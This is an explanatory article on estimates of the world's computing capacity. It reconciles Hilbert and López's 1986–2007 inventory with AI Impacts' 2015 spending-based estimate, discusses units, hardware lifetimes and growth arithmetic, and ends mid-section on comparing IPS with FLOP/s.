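# The growth of the world's computing capacity, and what a slowdown to near zero would mean for compute forecasts

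## What is computing capacity, and what makes it grow?

The world's computing capacity is the number of operations per second that all its computers could perform. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, took an inventory of computers from 1986 to 2007 and found that capacity had grown by 61 to 86 percent a year, depending on the kind of machine. The research group AI Impacts (2016) used another method to estimate capacity at the end of 2015, which implied growth of only 0 to 25 percent a year since 2007. Either growth slowed abruptly, possibly to zero, or at least one of the figures is misleading.

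### What the figures measure

Installed capacity is what all existing hardware of a given kind could do if it ran at full speed. Effective capacity is the part in use, which Hilbert and López put at only 6 to 9 percent of installed capacity for general-purpose computers over the two decades they studied. They based this share on the hours people spend at their machines, so a person typing a letter counts as using the whole computer, and the true share is lower. The gap between installed and effective capacity greatly affects the level of capacity but has little effect on its growth. If use had risen from 6 to 9 percent over the 21 years, effective capacity would have grown by about 64 percent a year, compared with 61 percent for installed capacity.

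Speed has no single natural unit. IPS, or instructions per second, counts the elementary steps a processor carries out; older statistics give it in millions, as MIPS. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, counts only arithmetic on decimal numbers and is the usual measure for supercomputers and graphics chips (GPUs). Hilbert and López chose MIPS because most records from the 1980s and 1990s use it, not because they thought it better, and they converted FLOP/s ratings into it where they had to. A processor's MIPS score depends on its architecture and on how fast data gets in and out, so the measure favours some designs over others. AI Impacts treated one IPS as similar to one FLOP/s.

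Capacity figures in both units exclude improvements in software. Better algorithms let the same chip do more useful work, so a 1-MIPS machine could carry out tasks in 2007 that a 1-MIPS machine could not in 1986.

A chip's FLOP/s rating also depends on the number format (or precision), which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less precise but allows more operations per second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in late 2022, performs at least 26 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, according to The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*. On 16-bit numbers it performs about 1,000 trillion, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware. The two ratings differ by a factor of almost 40, so a series that began with 64-bit ratings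 and ended with 16-bit ones would greatly overstate growth. AI chips now have a common unit of capacity, the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100.

The last distinction is between general-purpose and application-specific computers. General-purpose computers run whatever program the user chooses. Hilbert and López include PCs, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators in this group, and their 61 percent growth rate applies to it. Application-specific computers do a narrow job inside another device, and their growth rate was 86 percent. This group is too large and varied for a full count, so Hilbert and López covered three prominent types: signal processors (in modems and CD players, for example), microcontrollers (in anything from a microwave to a car) and graphics chips. The boundary between the groups has moved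 since 2007, when graphics chips mostly drew pictures on a screen, because their successors now train AI models.

### Two ways to estimate capacity

An analyst can count devices:

capacity = number of devices × speed per device, summed over all types of device

Hilbert and López worked this way. The alternative starts from money:

capacity bought = spending × speed per dollar

Speed per dollar is called price-performance. Short, Bohn and Baru used this second method for company servers in 2011, and AI Impacts later used it for all the world's hardware.

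The two methods agree in principle. If N devices cost p dollars each and run at speed s, then spending is N × p, price-performance is s / p, and their product is N × s, the same total that a count gives. But their errors have different sources. A count will be wrong if the analyst misses a type of device or misjudges its speed. A spending estimate needs a price-performance figure that matches what people actually bought, which isn't always the cheapest computing available, since they also pay for screens, batteries and reliability. Multiplying all spending by the price-performance of the best chip on the market therefore gives something closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

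The methods can also be mixed. For Nvidia's AI chips, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the speed per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a check on the chip counts. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of 8 and 15 percent are small for this subject, but they are for a single company with detailed quarterly accounts. AI Impacts had no comparable data for the whole world in 2015, when its estimate of one year's hardware spending ranged from $300 billion to $1,500 billion.

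### From two estimates to a growth rate

An estimate of capacity in a single year is an endpoint estimate. Two of them give an average annual growth rate:

annual growth = (later / earlier)^(1/years) − 1

Hilbert and López estimate that the combined capacity of both groups of computers was 7.3 × 10^14 IPS in 1986 and 1.96 × 10^20 IPS in 2007. Capacity therefore grew by a factor of about 268,000 in 21 years, or about 81 percent a year, compounded.

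Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. The conversion uses natural logarithms:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 13 months | about 500-fold |
| 58% | 18 months | 97-fold |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3-fold |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6-fold |

The 86 percent is the rate for application-specific computers. *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which first published the inventory, gave 58 percent as the rate for general-purpose computers. The 25 percent is the top of AI Impacts' range, and the 5 percent represents growth near zero.

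Writers on AI chips usually give growth as a yearly multiple instead of a percentage, so "2.5× a year" means growth of 150 percent a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. That is a doubling time of nine months by the formula, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

An error in the first or last estimate of capacity distorts the average growth rate, especially over a short span. Suppose capacity grows by 60 percent a year but the earlier estimate is twice the true value. The calculated rate is 55 percent over 21 years, which is a tolerable error, but 48 percent over nine years. If the earlier estimate is ten times the true value, the nine-year rate drops to 24 percent. A switch between number formats can by itself produce an error that large.

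### From purchases to a stock

Hardware lasts for years, so the capacity that exists today is the sum of what people bought in the past, less what they have scrapped:

capacity today = sum over past years of (spending × price-performance × share still working)

Economists measure a country's stock of machinery in much the same way, using what they call the perpetual inventory method. The OECD's manual for statisticians, *Measuring Capital* (2009), describes it as adding up past investment and correcting for retirement and loss of efficiency. An example for computers is AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which covers graphics chips and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For the graphics chips, AI Impacts multiplied each year's sales by that year's FLOP/s per dollar and by the share of chips still working, using a best guess that chips last six years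 on average.

The 2016 estimate multiplied a single year's purchases by three, on the assumption that hardware lasts about three years. This shortcut is exact only if purchases do not grow. If people bought 100 units of capacity this year and purchases have been growing by 25 percent a year, they bought 80 units last year and 64 the year before, so the stock is 244 units, not 300. With growth of 86 percent, it is only 183. AI Impacts pointed out at the time that when the stock is estimated from one year's purchases, assuming faster growth gives a smaller estimate.

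The faster computing capacity grows, the less the total depends on how long hardware lasts. That lifetime is uncertain, and studies of failures in large computing clusters imply about 3 to 9 years for a GPU. Epoch AI normally assumes a mean of 5 years when it adds up Nvidia's chips. When it tried 3 and 9 years instead, growth stayed at 2.3× a year and the total ranged only from 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At that pace, most of the chips in use are new, whatever lifetime is assumed. If purchases were flat, a lifetime of 9 years rather than 3 would triple the stock.

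Now suppose that purchases grow at a steady rate and lifetimes do not change. The stock is then a fixed multiple of the latest year's purchases (2.44 in the example with 25 percent growth), so stock and purchases grow at the same rate. Purchases are spending times price-performance, which gives:

(1 + capacity growth) = (1 + spending growth) × (1 + price-performance growth)

If spending rises by 5 percent a year and price-performance by 25 percent, capacity grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.25 = 1.3125, or about 31 percent a year. Adding the two percentages gives 30 percent, which is close, but adding is far less accurate when the rates are high. Hilbert and López give an example from data storage in which the number of devices doubles, the hardware capacity of each device triples, and compression software fits six times as much into the same space. Adding these increases of 100, 200 and 500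 percent would give a ninefold rise, but the actual rise is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36-fold.

Hardware lifetime does not appear in the growth equation because changing it shifts the stock only once. If purchases grow by 25 percent a year, replacing hardware every three years instead of every five would leave the stock about 27 percent smaller, but it would then grow at the old rate.

Computing capacity stops growing within one hardware lifetime if purchases level off. In the earlier example, hardware lasts three years and purchases have been rising by 86 percent a year, with 100 units bought in the latest year and a stock of 183. If people keep buying 100 units every year, the stock still rises to 254 in the first year, because the 100 new units replace an old batch of only 29. It reaches 300 in the second year and stays there in the third, since each year's purchases now only replace what people throw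 away. The stock's annual growth therefore falls from 86 percent to 39, then 18, then zero.

In this example, the capacity bought stopped growing, which is a much stronger condition than flat spending. If spending stays flat while each dollar buys 25 percent more speed every year, capacity still grows by 25 percent a year. Earlier studies that Epoch AI reviewed found that price-performance takes 6 to 15 years to rise tenfold, which is growth of 17 to 47 percent a year. If those rates held, capacity would keep growing just as fast with no increase in hardware budgets.

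Growth near zero therefore requires spending and price-performance to stall together, or one to shrink about as fast as the other grows. If spending fell 20 percent a year, it would cancel a 25 percent annual rise in price-performance, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But after nine years of such declines, the world's annual hardware spending would be only 13 percent of its starting level.

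## How fast did the world's computing capacity grow from 1986 to 2007?

The combined capacity of the computers that Hilbert and López counted grew by an average of 81 percent a year from 1986 to 2007. They put it at 730 × 10^12 instructions per second in 1986, 22.5 × 10^15 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 196 × 10^18 in 2007. These totals imply annual growth of 63 percent in the first seven years, 87 percent in the next seven and 95 percent in the last seven. Growth was still speeding up when the count ended, although almost all of the late acceleration came from graphics chips.

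### How Hilbert and López made the count

The inventory covers 60 technologies, from books to mobile phones, and draws on more than 1,100 sources. Most of it concerns storing and sending information. The computing part covers six families of general-purpose computers and three groups of application-specific ones, based on about 300 sources.

The machines in use in any year vary in age, so Hilbert and López rated each year's additions at the speed typical of that year. Rating the whole stock at the speed of the newest models would have exaggerated capacity. They interpolated to fill gaps in the records and looked for a middle value where sources disagreed. Where they had no data for a country, they used a typical profile either for members of the OECD (mostly rich countries) or for everyone else.

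They chose four evenly spaced benchmark years because three equal periods are the fewest that can show the shape of a growth curve. They did not use more because they had little data on how tightly people compressed their files, which affects the estimates for storage and communication but not for computing. They also made yearly estimates for computing, so they could date its turning points more closely.

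### Why there are two sets of growth rates

In 2011, Hilbert and López published annual per-capita growth rates of 58 percent for general-purpose computing capacity and 83 percent for application-specific capacity. In 2012 they published growth rates for total capacity, which were 61 and 86 percent. They describe the 2011 rates as per capita in the body of that paper but not in the abstract, where a reader could easily mistake the 58 percent for growth of the total.

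The totals in the 2011 paper confirm this explanation. General-purpose capacity rose from 3.0 × 10^14 IPS in 1986 to 6.4 × 10^18 in 2007, or 60.8 percent a year. Application-specific capacity rose from 4.3 × 10^14 to 1.9 × 10^20, or 85.7 percent a year. World population grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year over the period. Dividing the annual growth factors of 1.608 and 1.857 by 1.015 gives per-person growth factors of 1.584 and 1.830, which match the published rates of 58 and 83 percent. The right rates for the world's total capacity are 61 and 86 percent.

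### Where the growth came from

*How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more …* (Hilbert, 2014) splits each group's growth into growth from more devices and growth from faster devices. The table gives these rates in percent a year. The last row gives the combined rates, calculated from the four totals.

| | 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 | 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
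| General-purpose: number of devices | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| General-purpose: speed per device | 36 | 70 | 42 | 49 |
| **General-purpose capacity** | 47 | 82 | 56 | 61 |
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Application-specific: speed per device | 47 | 63 | 81 | 63 |
| **Application-specific capacity** | 70 | 87 | 101 | 86 |
| **Combined capacity** | 63 | 87 | 95 | 81 |

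Most of the growth came from faster machines. If general-purpose computers had only become more numerous, their capacity would have grown by 8 percent a year, not 61. (One sentence in Hilbert's text gives 61 and 86 percent as growth in the number of devices, but the table in the same paper shows that they are growth in capacity.)

General-purpose growth peaked in the late 1990s and then slowed. Hilbert and López describe a fairly stable rate of about 40 percent a year until the early 1990s, a peak of 88 percent in 1998 and a slower pace afterwards. Their 88 percent is not an ordinary growth rate, though. They divided each year's capacity by the sum of the capacities of all earlier years back to 1977. With steady growth over a long period this ratio equals the annual growth rate, but when growth speeds up the ratio lags behind. If r is the ratio, ordinary growth follows from two successive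 values:

growth in 1998 = r(1998) × (1 + 1 / r(1997)) − 1

Since 1998 was the peak, r(1997) was no higher than 0.88, and ordinary growth in 1998 was therefore at least 88 percent.

The combined total kept accelerating after 1998 because general-purpose computers had become a small part of it. Their share fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 20 percent in 1993, 16 percent in 2000 and 3 percent in 2007. Over any period, the growth factor of the total is the average of the two groups' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start. From 2000 to 2007 general-purpose capacity grew 22-fold and application-specific capacity about 126-fold:

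0.16 × 22 + 0.84 × 126 ≈ 109

The general-purpose machines contributed less than 4 of that 109, so their slowdown hardly affected the total.

The change in shares explains only part of the acceleration. If both groups had kept growing at their 1986–93 rates, the total would have grown by a little under 70 percent a year in 2000–07 instead of 95 percent. The rest came from application-specific chips, whose speed per device grew faster in each period. Hilbert attributes this mainly to graphics chips.

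Microcontrollers made up 90 percent of application-specific capacity in 1986, but graphics chips overtook them in the mid-1990s and made up 97 percent by 2007. That year, graphics chips accounted for about 94 percent of all the computing capacity in the inventory. Without them, the 2007 total would have been about 1.2 × 10^19 instructions per second, and average growth since 1986 would have been about 59 percent a year instead of 81 percent.

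The shares can also mislead about where this capacity was. AI Impacts notes that application-specific chips had 32 times the capacity of general-purpose computers in 2007, which is the ratio of the rounded shares, 97 and 3 percent (the totals give about 30). But many of the graphics chips were inside personal computers. Hilbert and López counted a PC's main processor as general-purpose and its graphics chip as application-specific, so a single machine could add to both groups.

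### What people used in 2007

General-purpose computing changed completely over the two decades. In 1986 pocket calculators held 41 percent of its installed capacity, more than any other kind of device. By 2000 personal computers held 86 percent, and by 2007 game consoles had taken a quarter. Hilbert and López also estimated how much of the capacity was in use, and by that measure phones, servers and supercomputers have larger shares:

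| General-purpose computers in 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handhelds | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | about 0% |

Counting hours of use raises the share of capacity that comes from servers and supercomputers, because they run for more hours a day than PCs or consoles. The effect was much larger in 1986, when servers and mainframes provided 89 percent of effective capacity and calculators were mostly unused.

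If the share of capacity in use in 2007 was within the 6 to 9 percent range for the whole period, effective capacity was roughly 4 to 6 × 10^17 IPS, out of 6.4 × 10^18 IPS installed. Installed capacity is easy to mistake for effective capacity. Vipul Naik's research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Naik, 2014), which include an extrapolation of the inventory, treat the 6.4 × 10^18 IPS as computation actually carried out. Hilbert and López did not estimate use for application-specific chips, so their work provides no basis for calculating the effective capacity of the combined total.

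The hours of use can be questioned. *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (Pinto, Brockway and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computing the world's desktops, laptops, servers, smartphones and supercomputers actually did in each year from 1975 to 2022. Its estimate for 1986 is of the same order of magnitude as Hilbert and López's, but its estimates for 1993, 2000 and 2007 are about ten times higher.

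For 1993 and 2000, different assumptions about hours of use explain most of the gap. Hilbert and López treated every PC as a home computer and assumed that servers run 8 hours a day. Pinto and colleagues assumed that office PCs are used 40 hours a week and that servers run around the clock. The longer server hours seem more accurate because servers stay on all day, although they may be mostly idle. The growth rates of 61, 86 and 81 percent describe installed capacity, which does not depend on hours of use.

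The gap in 2007 has different causes. Pinto and colleagues assumed only about twice as many hours of use, but they rated the average PC and server about five times as fast. The difference in speed does affect installed capacity.

### How far errors could change the growth rates

Hilbert and López considered their computing estimates less solid than those for storage and communication, because no accepted theory defines a natural unit of computation. They measured computing in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), using a short test program called Dhrystone 1.1. They rejected the SPEC tests because their designers revise them every few years, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

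Dhrystone consists of operations on whole numbers and text. It includes no decimal arithmetic, which is the main work of graphics chips and supercomputers. Any conversion from FLOP/s to Dhrystone MIPS is therefore partly arbitrary, and the chips that most needed this conversion supplied 94 percent of the 2007 total.

If the conversion overstated the speed of graphics chips tenfold, the corrected 2007 total would be about 3 × 10^19 IPS, and growth since 1986 would be 66 percent a year instead of 81 percent. Growth between 2000 and 2007 would change much less, because graphics chips already supplied most of the capacity in 2000 and the same error would inflate both totals. The full error would affect any comparison of the 2007 total with a later estimate made directly in FLOP/s.

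For general-purpose computers, the main doubt concerns the last benchmark year. According to Pinto and colleagues, Hilbert and López used a single factor to convert other speed ratings to MIPS, and because their performance data ended in 2006, they extrapolated linearly to 2007. The extrapolation probably added little error. If speeds were rising by 42 percent a year, a straight line through the last two years of data would put 2007 only about 9 percent too low. The single conversion factor, which Pinto and colleagues replaced with several benchmarks, probably accounts for much more of the fivefold difference.

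If PCs and servers were five times as fast in 2007 as Hilbert and López assumed, general-purpose capacity that year was about 2.4 × 10^19 IPS. Growth from 2000 to 2007 would then be 88 percent a year instead of 56, slightly faster than in 1993–2000. The slowdown after 1998, the only sign in the inventory that growth was losing pace before 2007, would disappear. This calculation assumes that the speeds for 2000 were right, which is plausible because Pinto and colleagues trace the gap in that year mainly to hours of use. The combined total for 2007 would rise by only 9 percent, because general-purpose machines are a small part of it.

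The limited sample of application-specific chips is harder to correct for. Hilbert and López chose three prominent groups to show that application-specific capacity exceeded general-purpose capacity and that the gap was widening. They left out simple logic chips and many other semiconductors. This omission can only make the estimate of total capacity too low, but it could bias the growth rate in either direction. If the missing chips were a large part of capacity in 1986 and improved more slowly than graphics chips, as microcontrollers did, the true combined growth rate was below 81 percent.

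None of these errors is large enough to turn fast growth into slow growth over the whole period. At 25 percent a year, the top of AI Impacts' range for the years after 2007, capacity would have increased about 108-fold in 21 years. The inventory shows an increase of about 268,000-fold. If the true rate was 25 percent, Hilbert and López overstated the increase by a factor of about 2,500, and the plausible errors are closer to a factor of ten.

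The inventory's computing series stops in 2007. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* extended the estimates of storage and communication to 2014 but not those of computing, and the later updates listed on Hilbert and López's project page are also limited to storage and telecommunications. The series by Pinto and colleagues continues to 2022 and shows average growth of 74.5 percent a year since 1975. But it measures computing done, not installed capacity, and leaves out game consoles, so it cannot directly extend Hilbert and López's series.

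## How did an estimate for 2015 come to imply growth of 0 to 25 percent a year?

The inventory ended in 2007, so anyone who wanted a later figure had to extrapolate from it or start again with other data. Vipul Naik's 2014 notes contain a guess so high that, at the prices AI Impacts knew of, the hardware would have cost a large part of the world's economic output. AI Impacts rejected the guess and made its own estimate from spending. The low growth rate was a by-product of that estimate.

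### Naik's guess for 2014

MIRI hired Naik partly to find out how quickly a government or company could expand its computing for a push towards human-level AI. MIRI's *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)* presents Naik's notes as a "quick and dirty" starting point for better research. Naik guessed that the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity, and that 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s was in use. He called the first figure an estimate and the second a guesstimate, and showed no working for either.

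The lower end is easy to reproduce. Starting from the 2 × 10^20 IPS that Hilbert and López found for 2007, seven years of growth at 86 percent, the rate for application-specific chips, give:

2 × 10^20 × 1.86^7 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22

The upper end, 10^24, is much harder to justify. Reaching it would have required capacity to grow 5,000-fold in seven years, or about 240 percent a year. That is more than twice the fastest growth rate in the inventory, which was for application-specific capacity in 2000–07.

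Naik may have counted idle time twice. He mistook the inventory's installed general-purpose capacity, 6.4 × 10^18 IPS, for work done, and he expected it to be 15 to 50 times higher by 2014, or 1 to 3 × 10^20 IPS. If general-purpose machines still made up 3 percent of the total, the total was 3 × 10^21 to 10^22 IPS, which reaches the top of his range for computing in use. His range for full capacity is 100 times higher, as if machines stood idle 99 percent of the time. But the extrapolated figure was already a capacity, so it needed no correction for idle time. This is only a guess at his reasoning. If it is right, the inventory supports just the bottom of his range for full capacity.

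### The cost objection

Naik warned that running everything at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy. A rough calculation supports this. Titan, a supercomputer whose costs appear in AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, performed 1.76 × 10^16 FLOP/s on about 10 megawatts. Reaching 10^22 FLOP/s would take about 570,000 Titans, which would use 50 petawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with the roughly 1 petawatt-hour that Naik thought all the world's computing used.

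But people can own more computers than they have the energy to run. If 99 percent of the capacity stood idle and drew little power, the lower end of Naik's range would fit his energy figure. The objection in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* is harder to answer, because someone has to pay for a computer even if it is never switched on.

The cheapest hardware that AI Impacts had found by April 2015 cost about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If hardware lasts three years, owning it costs $1 per GFLOP/s per year. For the lower end of Naik's range:

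10^22 FLOP/s = 10^13 GFLOP/s

10^13 GFLOP/s × $1 = $10 trillion a year

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $80 trillion. The lower end would therefore have cost about 13 percent of GWP every year, and the upper end about 1,300 percent. AI Impacts considered even 13 percent implausible.

Katja Grace described the same puzzle in terms of wealth in *Mysteries of global hardware* (2016). She tripled Naik's range to allow for growth up to 2016 and valued the hardware at $3 per GFLOP/s, for a total of $10^14 to $10^16. The world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up 40 to 4,000 percent of it.

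Grace then looked for an error elsewhere. Unusually low prices for large projects were unlikely to explain the anomaly, even if those projects held most of the hardware, because her price data already included supercomputers, and Titan cost no less per operation than the graphics chips inside it. An error in the wealth figure was also unlikely to explain it, because a comparison with annual output gave roughly the same result. AI Impacts also considered whether hardware lasts much longer than three years. This would explain little, because old machines are a small part of a fast-growing stock. The entire stock of 2007 would have been only 0.02 to 2 percent of the capacity that Naik proposed for 2014. Naik's guess was therefore the likely source of the problem.

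The objection rules out the upper end of the range, because no plausible error in the price could bring 1,300 percent of GWP down to a believable share. The lower end is harder to rule out. If the true price had been about 45 cents per GFLOP/s, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost 1.9 percent of GWP a year, a share that AI Impacts accepted in its own estimate. AI Impacts later found records that imply prices well below $3 and has not resolved the discrepancy.

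### Was there already a puzzle in 2007?

A reader of Grace's post asked whether the 2007 figures showed the same paradox. Grace added a calculation using a price of half a cent per MIPS, from Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's work on computing trends. At that price, 2 × 10^14 MIPS of hardware was worth $1 trillion, or 1.5 percent of 2007's GWP of about $66 trillion, and she saw no paradox in that.

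The fit with hardware sales is weaker. Capacity was growing by about 95 percent a year at the end of the inventory. If hardware lasted three years, the stock would then be about 1.8 times the latest year's purchases, so a stock worth $1 trillion implies purchases of about $560 billion in 2007. But the revenue figures that AI Impacts quotes for 2009 are $193 billion and about $320 billion. The inventory may have been too high, or graphics chips, which held most of the capacity, may have cost less per instruction than the processors in the price data.

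Half a cent per MIPS is $5 per billion IPS, and the price for 2015 was $3 per billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts treated the two units as similar, so its figures imply that computing became only 40 percent cheaper in eight years, or about 6 percent a year. With prices falling that slowly, capacity could grow fast only if spending also grew fast.

### The replacement estimate, step by step

AI Impacts published its estimate on 16 February 2016, three weeks before Grace's post. It started from hardware spending in 2015, for which it had no single reliable source. The data company Statista had forecast $1,075 billion for 2015, but it had also forecast $418 billion for 2012 and about $447 billion for 2016, and AI Impacts could not tell why the forecasts differed so much. A press release from the firm Research and Markets gave revenue for 2009 far below Statista's figure, which suggested that Statista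 counted more things as hardware. AI Impacts settled on a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion, with the top 40 percent above the highest figure it cites.

The rest of the calculation takes four steps:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending in 2015 | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity bought, at $3 per GFLOP/s | 1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Stock, at three times one year's purchases | 3 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
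| After a downward adjustment | 7.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| After raising the low end to the 2007 level | 2 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The second row assumes that people mostly bought the cheapest hardware available. This assumption is generous here because it gives the most capacity that the money could buy, though it was cautious in the objection to Naik, where it gave the lowest possible cost. Both calculations use the same price, so if $3 was too high, AI Impacts overstated the cost of Naik's hardware and understated how much hardware the world had.

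AI Impacts made the downward adjustment by judgement. The stock might be smaller than estimated because purchases had probably been growing, so tripling the latest year's purchases would overstate the total, and because a lot of hardware was not the cheapest. It might be larger because hardware may last longer than three years and prices had probably fallen a little since April 2015. On balance, AI Impacts thought the estimate should come down, "but probably by less than a factor of four in total".

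A factor of four is not an especially large allowance. The cheapest stand-alone processors in AI Impacts' price survey cost $11 per GFLOP/s. If people had spent all their money on those, that alone would have reduced the capacity by a factor of 3.7.

AI Impacts also applied the adjustment only to the low end. It left the high end at 1.5 × 10^21, even though it believed that the true figure was probably lower than it had first calculated. Dividing the high end by four as well would give 3.75 × 10^20, which implies growth of at most 7 percent a year over the nine years that AI Impacts counted from 2007. Growth would be the published 25 percent if the high spending figure is right and no net correction is needed.

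### Where the zero came from

After the adjustment, the low end was 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than 40 percent of the 2 × 10^20 IPS that Hilbert and López had found for 2007. If both figures were right, the world's capacity had shrunk by about 10 percent a year. AI Impacts thought negative growth unlikely, so it raised the low end to the 2007 level.

The lower bound of 0 percent therefore rests on the assumption that capacity did not fall. The spending data alone are consistent with anything from −10 to +25 percent a year. The assumption is reasonable, because people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computers that were getting cheaper. But AI Impacts could also have removed the conflict by lowering the 2007 figure instead of raising the 2015 one. Lowering it would have raised the growth rate across the whole range. AI Impacts acknowledged that Hilbert and López might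 have overestimated, but kept their number.

### What different endpoints imply

The growth rate depends entirely on which later estimate is set against the 2007 inventory. All the rates in this table start from 2 × 10^20 in 2007:

| Later estimate | Capacity (FLOP/s) | Years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts for 2015, as published | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 9 | 0 to 25% |
| The same, over eight years | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 8 | 0 to 29% |
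| The same, before raising the low end | 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 8 | −12 to 29% |
| The same, before any adjustment | 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 8 | 5 to 29% |
| Naik for early 2014 | 10^22 to 10^24 | 7 | 75 to 240% |
| AI Impacts for early 2023, graphics chips and TPUs only | 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21 | 15 | 14 to 28% |

The first two rows differ because AI Impacts counted nine years between the estimates. It made the calculation in early 2016, but the later estimate is for the end of 2015, eight years after the end of 2007. Using eight years raises the upper bound from 25 to 29 percent, still far below the earlier rates of 61 and 86 percent.

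Naik's row differs from the others by much more than any uncertainty about intervals could explain. His lowest rate, 75 percent, is close to the inventory's long-run average of 81 percent. That similarity is not evidence that fast growth continued, because he seems to have derived his figures by assuming that it did.

The last row uses AI Impacts' 2023 estimate. Its best guess of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s implies growth of 22 percent a year since 2007, which is within the range that AI Impacts had published seven years earlier. The two growth rates are not independent, because both start from the same 2007 figure. If that figure was too high, both rates are too low. The later estimate also leaves out ordinary processors and, as AI Impacts noted in December 2024, probably uses the maximum speed of each chip, whereas the $3 price for 2015 came from benchmark tests, which measure speeds that chips reach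 in practice.

### Why assuming faster growth does not help

AI Impacts estimated the stock of hardware by multiplying a year's purchases by three, which is correct only if purchases do not grow. This assumption did not create the slowdown, because allowing for growth makes the estimate smaller. If purchases have been growing, there is less old hardware to add to this year's purchases. With a three-year life, the stock is 3.0 times this year's purchases at zero growth, 2.4 times at 25 percent and 1.8 times at 86 percent.

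If capacity had kept growing by 86 percent a year, the high estimate of purchases, 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, would give a stock of 9.1 × 10^20, not 1.5 × 10^21. But a rise from 2 × 10^20 to 9.1 × 10^20 in eight years is only 21 percent a year, which contradicts the assumed 86 percent.

A consistent answer needs a growth rate g that gives the same stock on both sides:

purchases × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)^2) = 2 × 10^20 × (1 + g)^8

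The growth rate g is about 25 percent for purchases of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s and about 5 percent for 1 × 10^20, the low end. AI Impacts' published upper bound is therefore about right for its inputs, but only because two small errors nearly cancel. Counting nine years made the rate too low, and multiplying by three made it too high.

These inputs are far from consistent with the old trend. If capacity had grown 86 percent a year from 2007, it would have reached about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2015, and people would have had to buy 1.6 × 10^22 of that in the last year alone. At $3 per GFLOP/s, this would have cost $47 trillion, or 59 percent of GWP. For the cost to be $1,500 billion, the top of AI Impacts' spending range, the price would have to be about 30 times lower, or roughly 10 cents per GFLOP/s. Uncertainty about how long computers last, or about which month the interval starts in,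 matters very little compared with a factor of 30.

### How the authors explained the slowdown

AI Impacts found such a large change in a long-run growth rate surprising and was unsure what had caused it, if it was real. It suggested that the price of computing might have been falling more slowly, or that people might have spent less on hardware, for instance because buying more no longer brought large returns. It tested neither explanation. On price, Muehlhauser and Rieber had found in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that computations per dollar were still improving exponentially, though they questioned how long this could last.

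Naik had already suggested something close to the second explanation. He thought consumers' demand for better technology might be weakening because computers had become "good enough" for most people, which would reduce the incentive to invest in improving them. He added that gamers, video editors and high-frequency traders might still pay for progress that would benefit everyone else. Weak demand is hard to reconcile with his own range for capacity, which required growth of at least 75 percent a year, but he did not discuss the conflict.

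Grace was just as tentative. She called the low estimate "our best guess for the solution to the original puzzle" and admitted that it created a second puzzle. She hoped to have time to look into that one, and left readers to speculate about it in the meantime.

Despite these doubts, AI Impacts used the result to project how many human brains the world's hardware could match. Most of the projections used a default growth rate of 25 percent a year, the top of its 0 to 25 percent range. The high case was 86 percent a year, the trend that AI Impacts believed had probably ended.

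The page now has a notice that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015, because of new information that AI Impacts has not yet incorporated. AI Impacts does not specify the information there, but it is most likely the evidence of lower prices, since the $3 figure supports both the case against Naik's estimate and the estimate that replaced it.

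## Did growth really slow after 2007, or were the two estimates not comparable?

Growth probably did slow after 2007, but only to somewhere between 25 and 60 percent a year. Estimates below that range come mostly from comparing two estimates in different units, and from using a 2015 price for computing that was about 30 times the price on a graphics card, for the kind of arithmetic the card does best.

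### What one instruction is worth

The 2007 estimate, based on a count of devices, is in IPS, and the 2015 estimate, based on spending, is in FLOP/s. AI Impacts treated the two units as similar.

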